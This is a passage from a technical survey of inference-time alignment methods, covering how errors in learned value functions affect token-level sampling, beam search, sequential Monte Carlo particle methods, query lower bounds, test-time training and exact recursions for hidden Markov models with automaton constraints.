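Token-level sampling takes few steps when V* is available, so V* must be hard to compute for any tilt that is hard to sample from. With a fair-coin base model and a hard constraint, computing V* for a prefix amounts to counting the completions that satisfy the constraint.

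Developers usually train an approximation V̂ instead. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a common recipe in which developers sample many complete responses (rollouts) from the base model, compute the tilt of each one, and train a network to predict this tilt from the response's prefixes by minimising the mean squared error. The conditional mean of the tilt given the prefix minimises this error, and it is V* by definition. With unlimited rollouts, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, V̂ would equal V*, but real training meets none of these conditions.

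Squared error is also a poor match for the task because it measures absolute differences, while the next-token rule depends on ratios between values. If the base model satisfies a constraint once in ten million attempts, a V̂ that equals zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 10^-7 but gives a sampler no guidance.

### A 10% error over 400 tokens

Even small relative errors in V̂ at each prefix can ruin a long response. In Example 3.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and the constraint forbids c. The exact value of a prefix without c is 2/3 to the power of the number of remaining tokens. V̂ is exact except that it overestimates the value of every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε.

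A token-level sampler that uses V̂ never writes c, but it picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.524. For a given number of a's, both the sampler and the target make every arrangement equally likely, so the total variation distance between them depends only on how many a's each one writes. A normal approximation gives these distances for ε = 0.1:

| Length H | Mean number of a's, target | Mean number of a's, sampler | Total variation distance |
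|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838.1 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows as H, while the random variation in their number grows only as √H. The distance therefore grows like ε√H until it approaches 1. Keeping it below 1% at 400 tokens requires values accurate to about 0.25% (ε ≤ 0.0025). Rejection sampling of complete responses is impractical here, because the base model avoids c for 400 tokens with probability below 10^-70.

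Small errors in V̂ accumulate at most in proportion to √H. If V̂ is always within a factor κ of V*, the sampler's next-token probabilities are within a factor κ² of the target's, and the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most 2(ln κ)². These divergences add up over the H positions, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and the target is at most √H · ln κ. For κ = 1 + ε, this is about ε√H. Rohatgi and colleagues state a looser bound of H · √(2 ln κ).

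They also ran the example with trained value functions. They fitted small networks to between 500 and 10,000 rollouts, for lengths from 5 to 10, and supplied the exact tilt at the last token. Token-level sampling was further from π* in KL divergence than a sampler that used the same networks but could also delete tokens, and the gap widened with length. These responses are very short, but the task is also very easy to learn.

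Errors accumulate more slowly if the sampler draws blocks of several tokens and uses V̂ only at the end of each block. In the example with ε = 0.1, a 400-token response drawn in blocks of ten involves only 40 biased choices, and the total variation distance drops from 0.37 to about 0.12. But the base model produces ten tokens without a c less than 2% of the time, so each block takes about 60 attempts. The average number of token draws rises from about 630 to about 24,000.

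### A value function that lags one token behind

Rohatgi and colleagues' Example 3.2 again uses the base model of independent fair bits with the tilt exp(number of ones). Suppose V̂ assigns each prefix the exact value of that prefix without its last token, so that V̂(0110) = V*(011). This estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, because each added bit multiplies the value by either 1.46 or 0.54.

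Because of the lag, V̂ gives the same value for 0 and 1 when the sampler chooses a bit, so V̂ has no effect and the output follows the base model's distribution. For 100 bits, the total variation distance between this distribution and π* is about 0.98. With reward equal to the fraction of ones and β = 1/H, the sampler scores 0.50 on the fine-tuning objective J at every length, while the optimum is 0.62.

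V̂ at the next position gives the exact value of the bit just chosen, one step late. An algorithm that can delete its last token and choose again could still use this information.

Training can produce a similar lag. In another of their experiments, the base model writes bits in blocks of K. The first K − 1 are random, and the last is 1 if the number of ones before it is odd and 0 if it is even. The reward requires every block to end in 0. The last random bit decides whether a block will meet this requirement. At that position, V* depends on the parity of K − 1 bits, which neural networks are notoriously slow to learn. One position later, the network only has to look at the bit that ends the block. With K = 5 and eight blocks, it learned the values at the ends of the blocks much sooner than the values one position earlier. A token-level sampler that uses a network trained only far enough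 to learn the end-of-block values picks the deciding bit at random, so it gets through all eight blocks only about once in 256 attempts.

### When the errors don't accumulate

A different kind of V̂ avoids the accumulation. V* has the property that the value of a prefix is the average, under the base model, of the values one token later. Suppose V̂ has this property too:

V̂(s) = Σ π_ref(a | s) · V̂(sa), over all next tokens a.

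Then V̂ is the exact value function of the tilt that gives each complete response y the weight V̂(y). Token-level sampling with V̂ therefore draws exactly from the distribution π̃ with that tilt, and the only error is the distance between π̃ and π*. If V̂(y) is within a factor κ of τ(y) for every complete response, the ratio of π̃ to π* is always between 1/κ² and κ². Proposition G.4 of Rohatgi and colleagues then bounds the total variation distance by √(2 ln κ) at any length, apart from the small error of the rejection step. For κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.44, while the bound on the ratio directly gives (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), or about 0.095.

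The V̂ that produces the surplus of a's lacks this averaging property. At a prefix without c, the average of V̂ over the next token is 1 + ε/2 times the exact value, while V̂ at the prefix is either 1 or 1 + ε times the exact value. The sampler still draws from a tilted distribution, but the tilt multiplies the weight of a valid response by 1 + ε for every a. At 400 tokens and ε = 0.1, the weight of the all-a response is too large by a factor of about 4 × 10^16. If V̂ had the averaging property, its values for complete responses would have to include this factor, which would violate any reasonable accuracy requirement.

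A fine-tuned model π̃ provides such a V̂. We can construct it by starting from any positive value at the empty prefix and multiplying by π̃(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) for each token. The averaging property holds because the next-token probabilities of π̃ sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues call this V̂ an implicit value function. They suggest that the proposition explains why implicit value functions guided token choices better than directly trained ones in earlier experiments, although implicit ones may be harder to learn.

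Token-level sampling with an implicit value function is the same as sampling from the fine-tuned model, so the cryptographic limits on trained models apply to it. Requiring V̂ to be within a factor κ on every complete response is also strict, since it allows no accumulated error in the fine-tuned model's probabilities for whole responses.

### Beam search fails even with exact values

Practitioners often combine a value function with beam search, which keeps a fixed number W of prefixes. At each position it extends every prefix by every possible token and keeps the W extensions with the highest values. It then returns the best complete response. With W = 1 this is greedy decoding. Beam search is meant to maximise reward, not to sample from π*, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, when guided by V*, it can get much less reward than sampling does.

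In their Example C.1, the base model generates fair bits, and π* weights each response's base probability by its reward. Take H = 40. A response that begins with 0 has reward 1 if its last 20 bits are all 0, and reward 0 otherwise. A response that begins with 1 always has reward 2^-19. Through the first 20 bits, the expected reward is 2^-20 for every prefix that begins with 0 and 2^-19 for every prefix that begins with 1, so beam search ranks the prefixes that begin with 1 higher. After 20 bits there are 2^19 = 524,288 of them, enough to fill any beam of that width or smaller. Beam search then returns a response with reward 2^-19, while a sample from π* has reward 1 with probability 1/3.

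Example C.2 has the same structure with the usual exponential tilt. The reward is 1 for the rare best responses, 1/2 for every response that begins with 1, and 0 for the rest. The temperature is β = 1/((H − 2) ln 2), or about 0.038 for H = 40. Beam search returns a response with reward 1/2 at any width up to 524,288. Samples from π* have an average reward of about 2/3, and the best of twenty samples almost certainly earns the full reward.

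Beam search guided by V* can miss the best responses because V* averages over the base model's continuations, and a branch with a low average can still contain a few excellent responses. A value function that gave the highest reward still reachable from each prefix would let even greedy decoding find the best response. But averaging rollouts can't estimate this maximum, and computing it for the satisfiability reward would decide SAT. As the temperature falls, β · ln V* approaches this maximum and beam search eventually succeeds, but Example C.2 shows that a temperature of order 1/H may not be low enough. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search is better than sampling at maximising reward in other cases.

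### Learning how often to reject

Besides suffering from inaccurate values, token-level sampling can waste draws. If the local maximum is unknown and the sampler uses the same M for every prefix, it rejects almost every draw at a prefix where all continuations have low values. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, propose learning a suitable M for each prefix. Their theory covers any model that generates its output in steps, including autoregressive and diffusion models, and requires only samples from the base model. If all rewards divided by β lie between −B and B, the general bound for a fixed M is e^(2B) draws per step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, this is about 22,000.

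The method trains V̂ as usual, then trains a baseline function b(s) to predict a level that the values one step later rarely exceed. The sampler accepts a proposal a with probability V̂(sa)/b(s), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Proposals whose values exceed the baseline therefore appear less often than they should, which is the only error the baseline introduces. The user chooses δ, the maximum allowed probability that a proposal's value exceeds the baseline. Training scales the baseline up until the Chernoff bound, a standard upper bound on tail probabilities, guarantees that this probability is at most δ. A smaller δ makes the samples more accurate but increases the number of rejections.

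Madhow and colleagues bound the total variation distance by a constant times

δ · Σ exp(J_t), over all steps t.

Here J_t is the minimum of the training objective at step t. It is small when some baseline tracks the values closely, and also depends on δ. The expected number of draws at step t is at most a constant times exp(J_t). Both bounds hold up to the statistical error of training and assume that at every prefix a fixed fraction of proposals falls below the baseline.

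This distance is measured from the distribution that exact token-level rejection sampling would produce with the same V̂, which may be far from π*. In the example with the surplus of a's, a perfect baseline would reproduce the surplus. Madhow and colleagues separately bound the error from V̂ by e^(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed mean squared errors of ln V̂ over all steps. If the error per step is constant, this bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does in that example. The factor e^(2B)/2 is about 11,000 for B = 5, so the guarantee is useful only if V̂ is very accurate.

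Madhow and colleagues' main result is that the method needs 7 times fewer base-model queries than best-of-n and 12.5 times fewer than step-by-step rejection sampling. They measured this on a diffusion model that generates points in a plane, not on a language model. The reward is 1 in a region that the base model reaches about once in a thousand samples. Compared with drawing one unguided sample, the method with learned baselines took 5.5 times as many queries, rejection sampling took 69 times as many, and best-of-n took 40 times as many. They set n to 40 because the resulting samples looked similar to those of the other two methods.

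Madhow and colleagues report that best-of-n needs n = 45 to reach the rewarded region as often as the learned baselines do, which implies that the baselines reach it about 5% of the time. At the temperature they used, 0.2, π* would reach it about 14% of the time. They attribute the gap to errors in V̂. They closed most of it by drawing three samples with a slightly looser baseline and keeping the best, which took 10 times as many queries in total as one unguided sample.

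The savings over best-of-n were smaller on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The task was to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C, with a reward of 1/3 for each correct first letter.

| Method | Mean reward | Queries relative to an unguided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of 2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
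| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The learned baselines used 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-2, and the differences in reward were within the margin of error. They used 87% fewer queries than rejection sampling at β = 0.1. These counts exclude training, which took 5,000 LLaDA samples for the value function and another 2,500 for the baseline, all for a single prompt. Madhow and colleagues also trained one value function on 410 prompts and tested it on 102 new ones, using a reward model to score the responses. In that test, the learned baselines used 12% fewer queries than best-of-2 and reached a similar reward (3.85 against 3.96).

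## Particle methods and the minimum number of value queries

Token-level sampling builds one response and never revisits a choice, so errors in V̂ accumulate along it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also called particle filtering, can avoid this accumulation by extending many partial responses in parallel and replacing low-value ones with copies of high-value ones.

### Extend, weight, resample

SMC keeps N partial responses of equal length, called particles. They start as N copies of the empty prefix. At each position the algorithm works as follows:

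1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(sa)/V̂(s), where s is its old prefix and a is the new token.
3. Draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. A particle with a large weight may appear several times in the new set, and one with a small weight may disappear.

After the last token, the algorithm returns one particle, again drawn in proportion to the weights.

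Without the third step, this would be importance sampling from the base model. The weights along a response y multiply to τ(y)/V̂(∅), where ∅ is the empty prefix, because V̂ equals the tilt on complete responses and the intermediate values cancel. Resampling shifts computation to promising prefixes well before the responses are complete.

In the example where the base model picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and c is forbidden, exact values give weight 3/2 to a particle that draws a or b and weight 0 to one that draws c. At each position, about a third of the particles draw c and are replaced by copies of the others. With 32 particles, the probability that all of them draw c at a given position is 3^-32, so the probability that this happens anywhere in 400 tokens is about 2 × 10^-13. If it doesn't happen, the output is an exact sample, because a and b get equal weights.

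Cancellation also stops errors from accumulating. When V̂ overestimates every prefix ending in the token a by 10%, token-level sampling ends up at total variation distance 0.37 from the target. In SMC, a particle that has just drawn a gets a weight 10% too high, but the inflated value is the denominator of its next weight, making that weight too low by the same factor. With very many particles, the distribution over prefixes of any given length is proportional to π_ref(s) · V̂(s), so only the last token is biased. This bias disappears at the end of the response because V̂ is exact there.

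*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs no trained value function. It resamples only when the weights have become very uneven. When resampling has duplicated a low-reward particle, the algorithm proposes a replacement with a different ending and compares the two by sampling continuations of each. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. These figures measure accuracy rather than distance from a target distribution.

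### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on the error of SMC with a finite number of particles. For each length h, let π*_h be the distribution of the first h tokens under π*, which is proportional to π_ref(s) · V*(s). Let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref(s) · V̂(s). The bound depends on two quantities:

- the token-level coverage, written C_tok here;
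- the largest chi-squared divergence χ² of π*_h from π̂_h over all lengths h.

With N particles, the total variation distance between the output distribution and π* is at most

H · √(C_tok · (1 + χ²) / N).

Reaching an error of δ therefore takes at most H² · C_tok · (1 + χ²)/δ² particles. Each particle has H tokens, so the total work grows as H³.

The divergence equals the product of the means of V̂/V* and V*/V̂ under π*_h, minus 1. Multiplying V̂ by a constant at one length doesn't change it. If V̂ always lies between half and twice V*, the divergence is at most 0.5625. Because the formula uses averages, the divergence can also be small when V̂ is badly wrong on prefixes that π* rarely produces.

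χ² can still be enormous if V̂ is near zero on a few good prefixes. For this case, Golowich, Chen and colleagues give another bound, valid for any M ≥ 1. It replaces 1 + χ² with M and adds, for each length h, the probability under π*_h that π*_h(s)/π̂_h(s) is at least M. More particles don't reduce these added terms. If V̂ nearly rules out a prefix that carries 5% of the probability under the tilted distribution, the bound stays above 5% unless N and M are both very large.

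The proof uses the average weight of the N particles at each position, multiplied over all positions to give a quantity P that the algorithm can compute during a run. P times the probability of returning y, averaged over runs, is exactly proportional to π*(y). If P were the same in every run, the output would be an exact sample from π*. In general, the output's total variation distance from π* is at most half the mean relative deviation of P from its average. Each average of N weights fluctuates by order 1/√N, and adding these fluctuations over H positions gives the factor H/√N in the bound.

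This bound can be very loose. For the 400-token example with an error of 5%, the bound is about 96 million particles even with exact values, although 32 are enough. The best possible dependence on H is an open question, but Golowich, Chen and colleagues also construct a case with exact values and a token-level coverage of 2 in which SMC needs at least on the order of √H particles.

That is a poor result when the values are exact, since token-level rejection sampling then works with a single response. SMC does worse because a particle's chance of survival depends on the weights of the other particles. With N = 1 there are no other particles, so the values have no effect and SMC returns a sample from the base model.

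Golowich, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by changing how the algorithm fills the next set of particles. It picks a random particle s from the current set, draws a token a from the base model, and accepts the extended particle with probability V̂(sa)/(η · V̂(s)). It repeats this until it has accepted N particles. The constant η must be at least as large as any ratio V̂(sa)/V̂(s). The total variation distance is then at most

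(1/√N) · Σ √(χ² at length h), over all lengths h,

and the expected work is of order N · H · η. With exact values the bound is zero for any N, and with N = 1 the method is token-level rejection sampling. In the 400-token example with the 10% error, the bound gives about 145,000 particles for an error of 5%, compared with 96 million for ordinary SMC.

### Rejecting whole runs

Both bounds fall only as 1/√N, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many particles. If V̂ is within a factor κ of V* at every prefix, a final rejection step makes the error fall exponentially. After each run, the algorithm accepts the output with probability P/(2κ), or always if P exceeds 2κ. If it rejects the output, it discards all the particles and starts again.

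This works because accepting with probability proportional to P makes the accepted outputs follow π*. The only error comes from runs in which P exceeds 2κ. With one particle, P is τ(y)/V̂(∅), and the method is ordinary rejection sampling of complete responses, for which P varies enormously. With N particles, the relative variance of P is roughly H/N, so making N proportional to H keeps P close to its mean. That mean lies between 1/κ and κ, so P rarely exceeds 2κ, and a run succeeds with probability at least about 1/(2κ²), or one in eight for κ = 2.

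More precisely, Golowich, Chen and colleagues prove that a total variation error of δ takes on the order of

H · κ⁴ · C_tok² · log(κH/δ)

particles and κ² · log(1/δ) runs. For fixed κ and C_tok, the total work is therefore about H², up to logarithmic factors. The backtracking walk of Rohatgi and colleagues, which builds a single response and sometimes deletes its last token instead of adding another, needs the same amount under the same assumptions.

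SMC can do more of this work in parallel than the backtracking walk can. A computer can extend all N particles and carry out all the runs in parallel, so SMC takes about H rounds, whereas each step of the walk depends on the previous one. For 400 tokens, SMC needs about 400 rounds, while the walk needs on the order of 160,000 consecutive steps. However, SMC's total work depends more heavily on the constants. It contains the factor κ⁶ · C_tok², compared with κ⁴ · C_tok for the walk. When both constants are 2, SMC's factor is eight times as large.

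When only the average-case condition on χ² holds, the SMC theorem gives H³ work instead of H², but it still guarantees a small total variation distance.

Particle methods can't keep N fixed as responses get longer. A method is myopic if it chooses its particles at each position without using values from later positions, as SMC does. Golowich, Chen and colleagues show that with at most log H/(4 log log H) particles, no myopic method comes within total variation distance 1/3 of every target, even if C_tok is 2 and V̂ is within a factor of e³ (about 20) of V*. This result shows that N must grow with response length, but it isn't a practical obstacle, because with natural logarithms the formula exceeds two only when responses have more than about 2 × 10^11 tokens.

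### When successive values nearly agree

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse SMC under a different condition, which compares values of V̂ with each other instead of with V*. The Bellman error ε measures how far V̂ departs from the averaging property of V*. At every prefix s, V̂(s) and the average of V̂(sa) under the base model must be within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. They also assume that adding one token changes V̂ by at most a factor of L in either direction.

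Under these assumptions, a total variation error of δ takes at most

L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. If ε is at most a constant divided by H, the power of 1 + ε is bounded by a constant. The number of particles then grows as H/δ and the work as L⁶ · H²/δ.

The factor L⁶ comes from using a naive proposal, which draws each new token from the base model without using V̂. For example, if one wrong step in a proof lowers the chance of success from 50% to 0.5%, L is at least 100 and L⁶ is at least 10^12. A hard constraint with exact values makes L infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply. Token-level coverage is a milder requirement because it limits only how much one token can raise the exact value.

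Zhu and Lu also analyse an alternative algorithm that requires work proportional to L. At each position, it draws a pool of candidate tokens from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to V̂. Once the response is complete, the algorithm computes the product P from the pools, treating each pool as a set of particles, and replaces the last accepted response with probability min(1, P_new/P_old). This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to correct a sampler that draws from a slightly wrong distribution. The error falls exponentially with the number of steps, but each pool needs about H² candidates, so the work grows as L · H³, up to logarithmic factors.

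In the example with one hundred weighted bits and an allowed error of 5%, Zhu and Lu's bound gives about 41,000 particles with exact values, while the chi-squared bound gives just under 6 million. If V̂ instead overestimates the value of every unfinished prefix ending in 1 by 10%, the chi-squared bound hardly changes, since the divergence is only 0.002. But the Bellman error is 0.1, which raises Zhu and Lu's bound to about 3 × 10^29 particles, far more than the 3 × 10^16 draws that exact rejection sampling needs.

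If Bellman errors of constant size are all in the same direction, V̂ can differ from V* by a factor of up to (1 + ε)^H near the start of a response. Zhu and Lu prove that if only L and ε are known, reaching a total variation distance of 1/3 takes at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2H/3) steps in the worst case. The bound applies to algorithms that have sampled from the base model along the response they return.

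They conclude that avoiding exponential work requires a small Bellman error. This is true if the Bellman error is all we know about the quality of V̂. But a V̂ that is always within a constant factor of V* can have a Bellman error that doesn't shrink as H grows, as in the example with the bits. In that case, SMC with a rejection step needs only about H² work.

### Tests on language models

Golowich, Chen and colleagues tested whether their two quantities predict the error of SMC in practice. The test requires a target with a known V*, so they used Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and with another prompt as the target. The tilt is the target's probability of a response divided by the base model's, and the exact value of a prefix is the same ratio for the prefix. They then distorted these values in 50 ways, using prompts that asked for the same story in other styles.

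With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the samples were less accurate when π̂_h was further from π*_h. In a separate test with exact values and 32 tokens, they were less accurate when the target was further from the base model. The researchers measured both distances by KL divergence because the chi-squared divergence was too noisy to estimate. They report that the chi-squared divergence was much larger than the number of particles in these experiments. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, but SMC still used V̂ effectively.

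Their results on mathematics problems are harder to reconcile with the theory. They ran SMC with 32 particles on MATH500, using an open-source process reward model as V̂, and returned the final particle with the highest score. Over 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the large majority of problems. On ten of the problems, they then made the scores more or less extreme and measured how often a random final particle was correct. Accuracy was often higher when χ² was larger.

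Golowich, Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, but also remove some correct ones. Losing correct solutions increases the distance from π*, but doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer. The error bounds for sampling therefore don't explain SMC's accuracy on such problems.

### Why constant-factor values cost about H² queries

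SMC with a rejection step needs about H² work when V̂ is accurate only to within a constant factor. Hayes and Sinclair, who refined Jerrum and Sinclair's 1989 method for turning approximate counts into samples, asked in 2010 whether fewer queries could be enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove in their paper on test-time training that no algorithm can do substantially better.

In their setting the tokens are bits. A query supplies a prefix s and returns an estimate of its tilted probability π*(s), which is accurate to within a constant factor and exact for complete responses. For a language model the estimate is π_ref(s) · V̂(s)/Z, so a query amounts to one call to the base model and one to V̂. No algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than H²/log² H comes within total variation distance 1/10 of every target, even if the estimates are always within a factor of 3.24 of the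 true probabilities. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of H²/log² H, so it gives no minimum number of queries for a particular length H.

With exact values, the next-token rule needs only H queries, since one query per position gives the probability of one bit and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of the other. No algorithm can do much better in general, because if π* always returns the same hidden response, the answer to every query is 0 or 1 and reveals at most one of the H bits.

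A small example from the same paper shows how a constant-factor error can hide information. Suppose π* returns either a string of H ones or a string of i ones followed by zeros, each with probability 1/2, and i is unknown. With exact values, a prefix of t ones has probability 1 if t is at most i and 1/2 otherwise, so a binary search finds i in about log₂ H queries, or about 10 for H = 1,000. If the estimate is instead 1/2 for every prefix of either string, it is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but the binary search no longer works. The algorithm has to test the possible branching points one at a time, which takes a number of queries proportional to H.

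### A biased first bit

To raise the lower bound from H to H², Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi hide a bias in the first bit of the response. Let v be a secret bit and γ a constant between 0 and 1. A response drawn from the target starts with v with probability close to (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is about 0.64 for γ = 0.8. An accurate sampler must reproduce this bias, so it has to determine v. The estimates for the two possible first bits are equal, so the sampler can determine v only from longer prefixes.

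The rest of the response consists of about H/log H blocks, each with a number of bits proportional to log H. The bits in each block determine whether the response's weight is multiplied by 1 + γ or by 1 at the end of that block. If the response begins with v, exactly half of the possible values of a block get the factor 1 + γ. If it begins with the other bit, all but a small fraction ε of them do, where ε is of order log H/H.

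A response loses this factor at most once, because after the first loss the remaining blocks follow the same rule as on the side of v. There are enough blocks that almost every response on the wrong side loses the factor somewhere, which produces the bias in the first bit. The estimate for a prefix reflects only the blocks in that prefix, so it misses at most one future loss and stays within a constant factor of the true value.

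Each completed block that the algorithm examines is like a coin flip. The factor 1 + γ appears with probability 1/2 on the side of v and with probability 1/2 − ε on the other side. Telling these two coins apart takes about 1/ε² flips, which is of order H²/log² H. If ε is 0.001, for example, that is about a million flips. Following one response to the end doesn't help much, since it gives about H/log H flips and the loss changes only one of them.

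The estimate for a long prefix is a product over all its blocks, so a single query could reveal many coin flips at once. To prevent this, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also make the second half of each block a key that depends on everything before it. A prefix with a wrong key has probability zero. If an algorithm skips ahead to a long prefix, it will almost certainly have a key wrong, and the query will return zero and reveal nothing about the flips. The algorithm therefore has to work through the blocks in order, and each query reveals at most one new flip.

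### The bound for KL error

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats implies a total variation distance of at most 1/10, so the lower bound already covers KL errors that small. A variant covers larger ones. For a fixed γ, reaching KL(π* || π̂) ≤ K takes at least on the order of

H² / (K² · log² H)

queries. The proof joins a number of independent copies of the construction proportional to K, each with its own secret bit. A total divergence of K leaves at least one copy with a small error, so the sampler must have learned that copy's bit. Each copy has a length proportional to H/K, which explains the factor 1/K².

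The theorem for this variant gives a nearly quadratic bound for constant K, but a bound of only about H, up to logarithmic factors, for K = √H. It is therefore weaker than Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi's introductory statement that algorithms with fewer than quadratically many queries can't achieve a KL error that grows more slowly than H.

### Sampling from a known class

The lower bound assumes that the algorithm knows almost nothing about the target. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove that about H · √(log |F|) queries are enough if the algorithm instead knows a finite class F of distributions that contains π*, where |F| is the number of distributions in the class. This bound grows more slowly than H² whenever log |F| does.

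They first present a simpler algorithm that needs about H · log |F| queries for a fixed error. Its current guess at π* is the mixture of the class, which is the average of all distributions still under consideration. κ again denotes the accuracy of the estimates.

1. Draw a response from the mixture one token at a time. At each prefix s, query the estimate for every possible next token a.
2. If some estimate is at least 2κ times the mixture's probability for sa, stop. Discard every distribution in the class whose probability for sa is less than the estimate divided by κ, and return to step 1 with the mixture of those that remain.
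3. If many draws in a row reach full length without stopping, keep the current mixture. Draw complete responses y from it and accept each with probability π*(y) divided by 2κ times the mixture's probability for y.

Step 2 never discards π*, because the estimates are accurate to within a factor κ. It also removes at least half of the class, because every distribution that remains gives sa at least twice the average probability, and at most half of a set of non-negative numbers can be at least twice their average. The class can therefore shrink at most log₂ |F| times. Step 3 is rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of about 1/(2κ), which is possible because the estimates are exact for complete responses.

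For example, let F contain 1,024 distributions, each of which always returns a different ten-bit string, and let the estimates be exact, so that κ = 1. The mixture gives each value of the first bit probability 1/2. The estimate for the correct value is 1, twice as much, so the algorithm discards the 512 distributions with the wrong first bit. The second bit halves the class again, and after ten halvings only π* remains. In general the algorithm can stop much earlier, as soon as the mixture is close enough to the target for rejection sampling.

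The simple algorithm repeats its draws about 1/δ times to reach an error of δ, and it restarts from the empty prefix after every halving. The full algorithm keeps a set of partial responses, as SMC does, and continues from the prefix where it stopped. It duplicates or removes partial responses at random so that their expected numbers stay correct. The random errors from different halvings partly cancel, so their total grows only as √(log |F|). The full algorithm also abandons most prefixes whose estimates are far below the mixture's probability, which saves queries on responses it would almost certainly reject later. Its dependence on the error is a power of log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ.

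### The link to test-time training

In test-time training, a developer updates a model's weights while the model works on a particular prompt, using its partial answers and the feedback on them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi give the example of AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning at test time and was the first system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

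They interpret their algorithm as an abstract version of this process. The mixture corresponds to the model and generates partial responses, the estimates provide feedback, and discarding distributions corresponds to updating the weights. The class F represents what the architecture can express. A query that rules out half of F changes the mixture everywhere, just as a weight update changes a model's predictions at many prefixes at once. If F contained every possible distribution, feedback at one prefix would give little information about unrelated ones, and the quadratic lower bound would apply.

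How much this helps depends on the size of the class. If 100 parameters of 16 bits each determine the tilt, the class has 2^1600 members and √(log |F|) is about 33, so the bound is roughly 33 · H before constants. With a billion such parameters, √(log |F|) is about 105,000, and the bound is smaller than H² only for responses longer than about 105,000 tokens. The number of queries is also proportional to the vocabulary size and to κ¹², which is 4,096 for κ = 2.

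The theorem also covers only the number of queries. To compute the mixture, the algorithm must enumerate every member of F, which is impossible for a class with 2^1600 members. It also needs the probability that each member assigns to any prefix. For a class of reward tilts, this requires the exact value function of every candidate, and computing even one of them can be intractable. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi suggest looking for versions that call an optimiser instead of enumerating the class. Practical test-time training adjusts weights with an optimiser, but the theorem doesn't show that this finds a good mixture.

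The upper and lower bounds for known classes don't match either. The quadratic lower bound holds for a class with log |F| of about H⁴, but the algorithm loses its advantage once log |F| reaches H². The following table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and treats the vocabulary size and κ as fixed.

| Size of the class, log \|F\| | Queries that some class of this size requires | Queries that are always enough |
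|---|---|---|
| log H | H | H |
| H | H | H^1.5 |
| H² | H | H² |
| H³ | H^1.5 | H² |
| H⁴ | H² | H² |

The number of distributions is also a crude measure of a class. Two classes of the same size can differ greatly in how much one query reveals, and learning theory has finer measures that account for this. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi leave open which of these measures determines how many queries sampling requires, and whether their algorithm still works when V̂ is accurate only on average, as in the chi-squared condition for SMC.

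## Base models and rewards whose structure makes sampling tractable

Particle methods take an approximate value function as given and correct its errors. Some base models and rewards make this correction unnecessary, because the values depend on few enough numbers that an algorithm can compute V* exactly or learn it from a moderate number of samples.

### A recursion for models with finite memory

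A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text with limited memory, which consists of its current hidden state, one of h possible states. At each position, it moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then writes a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. A finite automaton also has limited memory, and it checks whether a response satisfies the constraint. It reads the response from left to right and moves from state q to state δ(q, a) when it reads token a. The response satisfies the constraint if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

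If the base model is an HMM and the constraint is a finite automaton, the future depends on a prefix only through the hidden state z and the automaton's state q. Let F_t(z, q) be the probability that the response will satisfy the constraint, given these two states after t tokens. Then

F_H(z, q) = 1 if q is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise,

F_t(z, q) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(a | z′) · F_{t+1}(z′, δ(q, a)), over all hidden states z′ and tokens a.

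An algorithm can fill in this table from the last position to the first. The text doesn't show the hidden state, so the value of a prefix s with t tokens is an average over it:

V*(s) = Σ P(z | s) · F_t(z, q_s), over all hidden states z,

where q_s is the automaton's state after reading s. A standard method for HMMs, the forward algorithm, updates P(z | s) after each token. The next-token rule then produces an exact sample. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give this recursion and show that sampling H tokens takes on the order of H · m · h² steps, where m is the number of transitions between automaton states.

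One of their examples requires the phrase "gets cold" to appear. The automaton is in state A if it has made no progress, in B if the last token was "gets", and in C once the phrase has appeared. Suppose the base model's next token depends only on the previous one. After "gets", it writes "cold" half the time and never repeats "gets". After any other token, it writes "gets" with probability 0.1. The value in A is then 0.1 times the value in B at the next step plus 0.9 times the value in A at the next step. The value in B is 0.5 plus half the value in A at the next step.

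| Tokens left | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C |
|---|---|---|---|
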